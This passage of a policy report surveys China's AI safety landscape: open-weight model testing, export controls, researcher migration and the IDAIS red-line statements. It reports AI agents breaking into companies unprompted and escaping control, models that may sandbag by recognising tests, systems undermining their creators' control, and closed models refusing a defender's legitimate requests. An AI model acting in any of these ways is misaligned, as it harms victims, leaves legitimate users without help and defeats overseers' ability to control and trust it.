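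CAICT and CAISI differ partly because they test for different things. CAICT noted that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. For example, when CAICT and Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories and classed this as a new type of content risk. An American tester would probably not have counted that as a danger, and might have counted a refusal to discuss the same subjects as a fault.

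Each tester also has an interest in the result. CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry, CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, and Concordia AI took a fee from DeepSeek. These interests don't show that anyone distorted the results. Third parties can repeat many of the tests on the same model because its weights are public, which is harder with a closed model that its developer may change at any time.

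### The gap to the frontier

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the best closed models range from three to seven months. Sebastian Raschka, an independent AI researcher, put the gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026. He used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October, gave a longer estimate of six to seven months for open-weight models, but it covered only hacking.

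The two figures are compatible. Developers can train for the skills that popular benchmarks measure, so a model may catch up faster on a general index than on long, difficult hacking tasks. Z.ai's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one percentage point of one another on CyberGym, which suggests that the test no longer separates the best models, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is the best at hacking. Both estimates also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the actual gap between the leading laboratories is probably longer.

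The hacking figure is more useful for safety. It implies that defenders have about half a year between when a dangerous skill first appears in a closed American model and when it reaches a model that anyone can download. That is much longer than Z.ai's two weeks, though it helps only if people use the time.

### The dispute over open weights

Opponents of open release argue that users can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall a model once it is released. TC260's framework includes the same two concerns. Lawfare cited research from May 2026 that found removing safeguards quick and easy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends opening models in tiers, and only when there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 found it only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next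 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Supporters have three main replies. The first is that an open release lets a Chinese company short of chips reach users it could not otherwise serve. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and publishing the weights let other organisations run the model themselves (Scientific American).

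DeepSeek's policy also cites outside scrutiny. Researchers can run as many tests as they like on a downloaded model and study its internal activity. These methods have limits, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Even extensive testing could miss a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

An attack on Hugging Face illustrates the argument from defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that it fought the attack with a Chinese open model instead (Roytburg, 2026, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Delangue has a stake in the argument because his company distributes open models, but the problem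 he described is real. A refusal system can easily mistake a defender studying malicious code for an attacker. Registration of trusted defenders, which OpenAI and Anthropic already use, would solve part of this, but it would not help a small company that had not registered before it discovered an attack.

Some of these benefits do not require the latest model to be open. Most users would lose little if a company waited six months to publish its strongest hacking model, and the Hugging Face defenders might have managed with an older one. The case for delay is therefore much stronger than the case for a permanent ban, and it is strongest for the few skills that help attackers more than defenders. But a delay by one company achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

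Some American objections to open release concern economics and dependence more than accidents or terrorists. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", a complaint about who would pay for research. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint congressional report on 20 November that describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The chairmen compared it with the spread of cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks later had to remove at great expense. They also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

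The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without an internet connection, and no one in China can switch it off. The company can also usually replace the model more easily than a telephone network can replace its masts. But the committees have a point that much American use of these models is hard to track, and someone who found a hidden flaw would not know whom to warn. Their proposals include an American open-weight alternative and better records of which models are running where.

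Beijing has so far accepted the risk of open release. Webster inferred from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them unacceptably dangerous. Officials also saw clear benefits, since the models put Chinese technology into daily use around the world while American companies kept even their older models closed. By July 2026, however, analysts were warning that regulation might soon change (Shen, 2026, in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also reported signs that officials might sort models by risk and treat each level differently.

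### The draft export controls

The Chinese government had discussed a much tougher policy in private. From June 2026 the Commerce Ministry led talks on foreign access to China's best models, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign downloads of their models' weights (OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*).

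The draft released on 16 October is milder. It lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Deploying a restricted model overseas would require a licence, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

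The exemption probably exists for two reasons. Export controls work by stopping transfers, which is no longer possible once a model is on a public website. China also gains influence from open models, especially in developing countries, and strict licensing would undercut its claim that it shares AI while the United States hoards it. Concordia AI told its readers that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

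The exemption is awkward as a safety measure because a foreign company that the authorities could identify would need permission to install a restricted Chinese model under contract, while a criminal could download a published one without permission. The draft would address hacking directly by prohibiting exports of technology for generating malicious code and restricting exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

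How much this matters for open models depends on whether first publication counts as an export. GLM-5.3 is already public, so the exemption seems to cover it. A successor that was better at finding flaws would not yet be public, so officials could treat its release by Z.ai as the export of a restricted technology. That would give them a power over open releases that no Chinese safety rule now provides. They could use it to stop a dangerous model or to keep a valuable one from foreign competitors.

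## Recruitment and movement of researchers across borders

Anyone can copy a published model, but much of the knowledge of how to train and test models is unwritten, and researchers take it with them when they move between countries. They also keep friendships that may later make cooperation easier. The main studies of these moves count all AI researchers, so they give only background on the much smaller field of alignment.

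### Where leading researchers train and work

The longest series of figures began with the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The first edition (MacroPolo, 2020) sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences, which took about one paper in five that year. MacroPolo treated the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin, so someone from Wuhan who went to college in Ohio would count as American. Its figures for American institutions included graduate students and covered institutions with headquarters in the United States, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would presumably have counted as working in America.

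MacroPolo closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. The table combines its figures with older ones from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The American share of first degrees in 2022 comes from ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025).

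| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang put the shares working in the United States and China at 42 and 28 per cent, so differences of a few points mean little. The sample has also grown. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of about 10,000 of them. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that their data came from OpenReview, the conference's submissions website, where researchers enter their own career histories. Researchers who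 complete their profiles may differ from those who do not.

However, a separate count by The Economist supports the same conclusion. Nearly 70 per cent of researchers with a Chinese first degree were still in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

A bigger problem is that conference data cover only published work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish much of their best research, so an engineer who leaves a university for one of them may drop out of the count. Google employed more of the sampled authors than any other institution in 2022, and Peking University did in 2025. That change is probably partly due to American companies publishing less. The 41 per cent is a good measure of where people write papers, but a poorer one of where they build frontier models.

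The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many foreigners do research in China. The data cover 10,280 careers, according to a Chinese summary of an article by Ma, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). About 5,860 of these researchers took their first degree in China, and about 1,800 of those now work elsewhere. Ma and Yang put China's net loss at 1,729 researchers. If this figure is departures minus arrivals, only about a hundred of the roughly 4,200 researchers in China came from other countries. The same method gives roughly 2,300 foreigners among 3,500 researchers in the United States.

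In 2020 China was trying to improve education at home, bring Chinese researchers back from abroad and attract foreigners, according to *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020). Judging by these numbers, the effort to improve education has plainly succeeded. The attempt to attract foreigners has had little effect so far, despite a new visa for scientists and lucrative grants (*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, The Straits Times, 2026). In 2025 there were still 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every American researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

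### Leaving, returning and staying at home

The effort to bring Chinese researchers back is harder to assess, because famous returnees attract so much attention. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going home. According to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026), the number of returnees across all the sciences rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of those who returned over that period came from the United States.

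Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether Chinese AI researchers were leaving the United States in large numbers. They looked up where 100 researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample were in 2025, all of whom had a Chinese first degree and had been working or studying at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Sheehan called this result "honestly quite surprising" in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Earlier graduates stayed at a similar rate. Nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

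The ten who returned to China have had disproportionate influence. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023.

Most of the change since 2019 therefore seems to come from people who never leave China. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma described the pull of a "formidable" Chinese industry, with employers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the push of tighter American visa rules. Stan reported that Chinese AI and chip companies also give their engineers shares to keep them. Ma and Yang's data cannot separate the pull from the push, and both may influence a student who turns down a place at Stanford.

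DeepSeek is often cited as an example of a company built by researchers trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of people credited on the company's first five papers and found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions, while 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, but only three were still there.

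In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers that covered seven papers and 356 people. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 53.5 per cent of those with known affiliations. The 80 people with American experience were the most cited group, and most were now in China.

Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States trains researchers and then loses them, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 in 100 stayed. The results differ because the studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and checked who had left. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, a group that excludes nearly everyone who moved to the United States and settled there. The DeepSeek study is good evidence that a laboratory can get close to the frontier with staff trained mostly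 at home, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of Chinese researchers the United States loses.

The 2025 study's data also needs some caution because it came from OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of publications that can confuse people with the same name. It lists 15 DeepSeek authors as having current American affiliations, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people writing DeepSeek's papers. It also counts Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved back and forth between the two countries, although he made his career in China. The share with real American experience is therefore probably somewhat below a quarter.

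### Alignment researchers

In 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA. Ma and Yang found that the share had risen by four percentage points by 2025. Neither source gives separate figures for alignment researchers. If a safety team hired at random from this pool, about two-fifths of its members would be graduates of Chinese universities. Real teams may differ considerably, since many early safety researchers came from small social circles in Berkeley, Oxford and London.

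Figures for individual projects vary just as much. 凤凰网 reported that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university and that, according to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Both groups mainly build models.

Some well-known people in Western AI safety first studied in China. Lilian Weng, a graduate of Peking University, led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024. Dawn Song, who studied at Tsinghua, works on AI security at the University of California, Berkeley.

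Researchers who came to China after studying or working abroad helped build its AI safety institutions. Andrew Yao was a professor at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Xue Lan earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Yang Yaodong of Peking University earned a doctorate in London. This is a small sample, chosen because these people became prominent, but it suggests that foreign training mattered more to the Chinese safety field than to DeepSeek, perhaps because the subject began abroad.

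Yao, Xue and Zhou all returned to China before the United States began tightening its visa rules in 2018. Younger Chinese scientists are more likely to study at home. City AM reported that about three-fifths of the Chinese graduates in The Economist's count had done so. Younger scientists can read the same papers as their predecessors, but fewer will have worked with the people who wrote them.

Fellowships offer a shorter stay. MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars programme in Berkeley, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. One of its research fellows, Kristy Loke, studies AI governance in China and wrote part of the conference report by Graylin and colleagues. Such work helps Western researchers understand Chinese policy. Giving a place to a student from Peking University would do more to connect laboratories, but the student would need a visa.

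### American barriers

From 2018 the first Trump administration restricted student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang recalled that many Chinese students waited so long for a visa renewal that they could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Prosecutors charged a number of Chinese researchers in high-profile cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Several engineers said customs officers had searched their devices or those of friends.

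The Carnegie Endowment's *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* sorted the Trump administration's measures into security policies, immigration policies and pandemic travel bans. The travel bans have ended, but a 2020 order still bars many graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. According to 凤凰网, Damien Ma called for the order's repeal in November 2026, arguing that American progress at the frontier depends heavily on people from China.

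Stan reported that the administration has proposed charging employers $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. OpenAI or Google could pay this for a researcher they really wanted, but for a small independent safety group, it might equal a junior researcher's annual salary. Small groups did much of the early work on deceptive models, so the fee could hurt safety research more than it hurts the industry as a whole.

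Companies have added their own rules. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any business more than half owned by companies based in China or other countries where it does not sell its products, wherever the business operates. Anthropic argued that governments could legally force such owners to share data or help their intelligence services. The rule does not cover employees, so a Chinese citizen can still work at Anthropic. It may still affect recruitment, because people choose employers partly by what those employers say about their country.

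Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had helped to train Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn and attributed about 40 per cent of the decision to Anthropic's statements about China. Yao also believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the description of China as an adversary. One resignation does not establish a trend, and Yao's move to another Western laboratory is consistent with the finding that few Chinese researchers in America go home. Even so, a company that wants the best alignment researchers has a reason to describe security risks precisely and to avoid language that seems to cover everyone from a particular country.

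### Chinese barriers

China also restricts movement, though it publishes less about how. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the Americans would detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Such advice can seriously harm scientific contact even without a formal ban, because a cautious professor will turn down an invitation without asking what is allowed.

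Beijing has also become more protective of whole companies. In July 2026 it was consulting businesses on how to stop Western buyers from acquiring advanced technology and leading start-ups, according to a Financial Times article listed by the Hoover Institution. Acquiring a company can bring its entire team under a foreign employer at once.

Chinese engineers founded the start-up Manus and later moved it to Singapore. Meta announced at the end of 2025 that it was buying the company. By July 2026, Graylin and colleagues had heard an unconfirmed report that Tencent was acquiring Manus for more than Meta's competing offer. If the report is right, a team that had left China will end up working for a Chinese company.

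Founders have other reasons to think about where they register a business. Beijing is reluctant to let its leading firms list their shares abroad, and both central and local governments want stakes in start-ups. Graylin found that companies planning to expand overseas often resist, because state ownership counts against them in foreign markets. A business majority-owned by a Chinese company would also lose access to Claude under Anthropic's rule. These pressures could keep some founders in China and persuade others to leave before they have anything worth protecting.

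### Whether recruitment makes AI safer

Recruiters can argue that alignment researchers are most useful where the most capable models are. A graduate from Beijing who joins an American company's safety team can study unreleased systems, but in a university laboratory would have to work with published ones. Recruitment also spreads knowledge that papers leave out. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called this knowledge "the tacit layer" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). In safety work, it might include how to tell from a model's logs that it has detected a test, or which unusual results are worth investigating.

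Li expected elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders because they have the contacts and money to deal with the obstacles, but thought students and mid-career engineers would find it harder. This matters for alignment, where much of the detailed knowledge is held by the people who run the experiments rather than by well-known senior authors.

The loss to China's safety community could be large, however. Concordia AI listed 28 key groups in 2026, so the departure of three senior researchers without successors could weaken more than a tenth of them. The government could also lose experts it listens to, since a scientist who moves to California is unlikely to keep writing standards for TC260. For global safety, the worst case is that the only person working on deception at a Chinese university leaves to become the fortieth member of a well-funded American team.

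The loss to Chinese safety research is smaller if researchers who leave stay in touch or return later. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that researchers in the two countries have continued to collaborate despite their governments' increasingly heated language. A Chinese alignment researcher who stayed might not find work in the field, because independent posts are scarce and a university may prefer someone who improves models to someone who finds faults in them. If the researcher would otherwise have joined an advertising company, Chinese safety research loses nothing when an American safety team hires them.

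Security is the most serious objection to open recruitment. Members of safety teams may know which jailbreaks work, how a model performs on weapons tests and what an unreleased system can do. A government could pressure a researcher through relatives at home, even if the researcher had no wish to spy. A laboratory can reasonably check people before giving them access to this information.

Screening applicants by nationality would be a crude way to identify spies. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-trained people apply for safety jobs and two of them work for an intelligence service. A careful vetting process that catches both but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the others would turn away about 50 honest applicants, while a blanket ban would turn away all 998. Some rejected applicants would probably join a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist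 who lost a security clearance in 1950, left for China five years later and went on to lead China's missile programme.

Laboratories can also reduce the risk by controlling what researchers can access. Much alignment research can be done without secret information. The Peking University study of why safety training wears off used models that anyone can download, and a foreign fellow in Berkeley could do similar work without seeing a company's unreleased systems. Laboratories could then vet people strictly for the few jobs that involve dangerous capabilities and lightly for the rest.

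The last argument against restrictions is that they prevent personal ties between researchers. Joy Dantong Ma, then an analyst at MacroPolo, said in MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* in 2019 that freer movement of scientists would benefit both countries and make it easier to set global standards for AI ethics. The careers of Yao and Xue give this some support, since both had long experience of American universities before they helped to found CnAISDA. But personal ties cannot give CnAISDA the authority it lacks. They help when governments have already decided to talk and need people on each side who understand and trust each other.

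The United States is good at keeping the Chinese researchers who are already there, but this will not create many new ties with people in China. Short visits, fellowships and joint projects would do more, but they are also the easiest for a slow visa or an official warning against travel to prevent. Singapore may become an alternative place for researchers from China and the United States to collaborate, since they can work there without a visa from the other's government. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th.

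## Talks and joint statements among scientists

Since October 2023, senior AI scientists from China and Western countries have met five times to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and issued a joint statement each time. They cannot commit their governments to anything, and few of them run companies. But some of the Chinese participants advise the government or write standards, so ideas they endorse can reach Chinese officials.

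### How the talks work

The five meetings form a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its founders were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who set up Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Most guests are academics, but some are policy advisers or work for companies.

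The participants write the joint statements themselves. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that at the latest meeting, in London, they spent three days on the text and then signed it. Anyone who objects to a sentence can refuse to sign, so the drafters have a reason to keep the wording general or to invite people who are likely to agree.

Other meetings produce no public statement. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and AI crises. They used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Under this rule, a Chinese adviser can try out an idea without appearing to speak for Beijing.

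On the second day of the Beijing dialogue in March 2024, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of FAR.AI, an American non-profit. But officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything, and organisers have a reason to report it.

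In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Yao and former Google head Eric Schmidt also attended. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. AI safety was on the agenda at both meetings, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that the official summaries do not specify which dangers were discussed.

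Some closed meetings may also serve as publicity. On 18 July 2026 CnAISDA organised an evening dialogue in Shanghai on AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Its co-hosts included CISS and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a think tank within the state's foreign publishing group, so the hosts may have wanted technical advice, publicity or both.

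### The red lines of March 2024

The first dialogue, in Oxford, ended with a call for global action on AI safety (listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). At the second, in Beijing, the scientists named five things AI systems should never do or be able to do. The table paraphrases IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds what each line would probably require of a developer.

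| Red line | What the scientists ruled out | What a developer would probably have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability | Test whether an agent can move its own weights to another machine, and keep people involved in any training that AI carries out |
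| Power seeking | Actions by a system that "unduly" increase its power and influence | Give agents only the access and money they need, and watch for attempts to get more |
| Weapons | A system that substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or that breaches the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | Compare what people can do with and without the model, and remove the dangerous knowledge |
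| Cyberattacks | A system that can by itself carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or similar harm | Test complete attacks on realistic networks with the safeguards switched off |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross another line | Show that the model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test |

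The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system *can* do, which makes them stricter than a ban on the behavior alone. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks, but a model capable of a serious attack would cross the red line even if it refused to carry one out. Moonshot weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is closer to what the scientists asked for, provided further training does not restore it.

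The first line requires human assistance as well as approval. If a laboratory's AI designed and trained its successor and a manager only had to sign a form, the manager would have approved the work but not helped with it, so on a strict reading the system would have crossed the line. Leading laboratories are moving toward this kind of automation, and few people would have expected the assistance requirement to matter so soon.

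OpenAI's agents may have crossed the red line on cyberattacks in July 2026, when they broke into two companies without anyone telling them to. Whether they did depends on what counts as "serious" losses, for which the scientists gave no figure. The scientists had asked for tests that would make the red lines measurable before there was a real risk of crossing them, but no agreed test existed when the agents escaped.

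Deception is the hardest to test for, and the other tests are reliable only if the model is not deceiving the testers. A model that can recognise a hacking test and deliberately fail it will appear to be below the line on cyberattacks.

The scientists also described how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Developers would have to show that their systems are safe through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Countries would open their markets only to developers whose home regulations had passed an international audit. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

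The audit is the boldest of these ideas because it would make access to foreign customers depend on safety rules. It is probably also the least acceptable to the two governments. Trump has rejected global regulation of AI, and Cai Cuihong's objection to "intrusive audits" suggests Beijing would resist inspection too.

### From Venice to London

At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed institutions that might enforce such limits. According to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research on independent verification, with an international body to coordinate the work. Developers would have to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. In the version published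 by Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists acknowledged that states would eventually need to go further than setting up this body.

At the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They had previously treated loss of control mainly as a future problem. They asked for safety assurances from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines on behaviour that countries could verify. Focusing on behaviour makes sense because an inspector can more easily establish what a system did than everything it might be able to do. But a limit on behaviour may also come too late, since the first violation could be disastrous.

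The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with attackers who use AI. The signers warned that within a year non-state groups with little technical skill might have some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now. They asked countries to cooperate against both this threat and the spread of biological misuse. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell signed, as reported in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

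Governments find misuse by non-state actors an easier subject to accept than loss of control. Bessent later said he wanted guardrails against "non-state actors", and Graylin found Chinese regulators more open to proposals about criminals and terrorists. The scientists may have noticed this, and they may also have been reacting to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners that month.

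### Other documents with Chinese participants

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of research, so people with different views on policy can contribute to it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its 2026 advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback to the chair, Bengio (2026), and did not endorse any policy. Yao and Zhang were the two senior advisers from Tsinghua. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, called the report the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

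Chinese institutions have also presented the report to readers at home and abroad. Liu and Yuan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University, discussed it within weeks in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* and asked whether the world had become safer since the first edition. China Daily emphasised the passages on TC260's framework and the 17 companies' voluntary commitments. Participation therefore gives China some recognition as well as a channel for scientific advice.

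The Singapore Consensus (Casper, Mindermann et al.) is a research agenda that came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and government safety institutes in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all as individuals. It adds a fourth area, society's resilience to accidents and misuse, to the previous year's three (assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release). It argues that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough.

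Some of their priorities bear on Chinese open-weight models. They want developers to try retraining a model to cause harm before releasing it, to find out what an attacker could do with it. They also want ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that further training cannot easily restore it. The Peking University group tried to explain why such restoration is easy. They consider careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

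Fourteen contributors worked for companies, universities or institutes based in mainland China, including four from Shanghai AI Laboratory, two from CAICT and one each from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also contributed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, three of the developers with the most at stake in the advice on open models, had no listed contributors.

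In September 2025, a group of scientists and public figures urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Zeng Yi was among the supporters. In October, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Chinese scientists were among the signers. Chinese officials treat development as the first priority, so a call for a ban departs further from Chinese policy than a call for red lines, and signing it is stronger evidence of a scientist's own opinion.

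Chinese bodies also convene foreign experts. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in China, reports that Zeng chaired a discussion in March 2026 among more than 50 experts from around the world about a planned report on frontier risks. Consulting foreigners on a Chinese draft gives Chinese scientists more control over the agenda, though foreign critics may trust the result less.

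A small group of Chinese names appears again and again in these documents.

| Person | Main post | Part in the joint documents |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two computer science and AI schools at Tsinghua | Signed all five IDAIS statements; steering committee in Singapore |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua | Co-founded IDAIS and signed in London; steering committee in Singapore |
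| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's institute on international AI governance | Signed in Shanghai; steering committee in Singapore |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; founding chair of CISS | Signed in Shanghai |
| Zhou Bowen | Director, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Steering committee in Singapore |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | Signed in Shanghai; steering committee in Singapore |
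| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | Signed in Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Supported the 2025 appeal for red lines |

The participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* is the source for Yao's early signatures. Zhu is the only person in the table who founded a leading Chinese model developer.

### The Shanghai forum of July 2026

Concordia AI held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum on 19 July 2026, during the World AI Conference. Bengio, Zhou and Xue took part with Alondra Nelson, who directed White House science policy under President Biden, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology. They discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance, according to Concordia AI. Fu Ying had publicly disagreed with Bengio about open models the year before.

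More than 20 experts attended the forum, which covered monitoring frontier risks, emergencies in which agents escape control, and managing frontier risks from a global perspective. The organisers released five pieces of work, including technical tools, standards for grading risks and emergency plans (第一财经's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026)). That report came from the state broadcaster, CCTV. State media do not usually publicise subjects the authorities consider unwelcome, so the coverage suggests that discussing loss of control in public is now acceptable.

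Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* quotes Tse as saying that many experts at the conference's forums feared threats were developing faster than society's defences. He had also noticed more talk in China about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, concerns similar to those raised at the London meeting.

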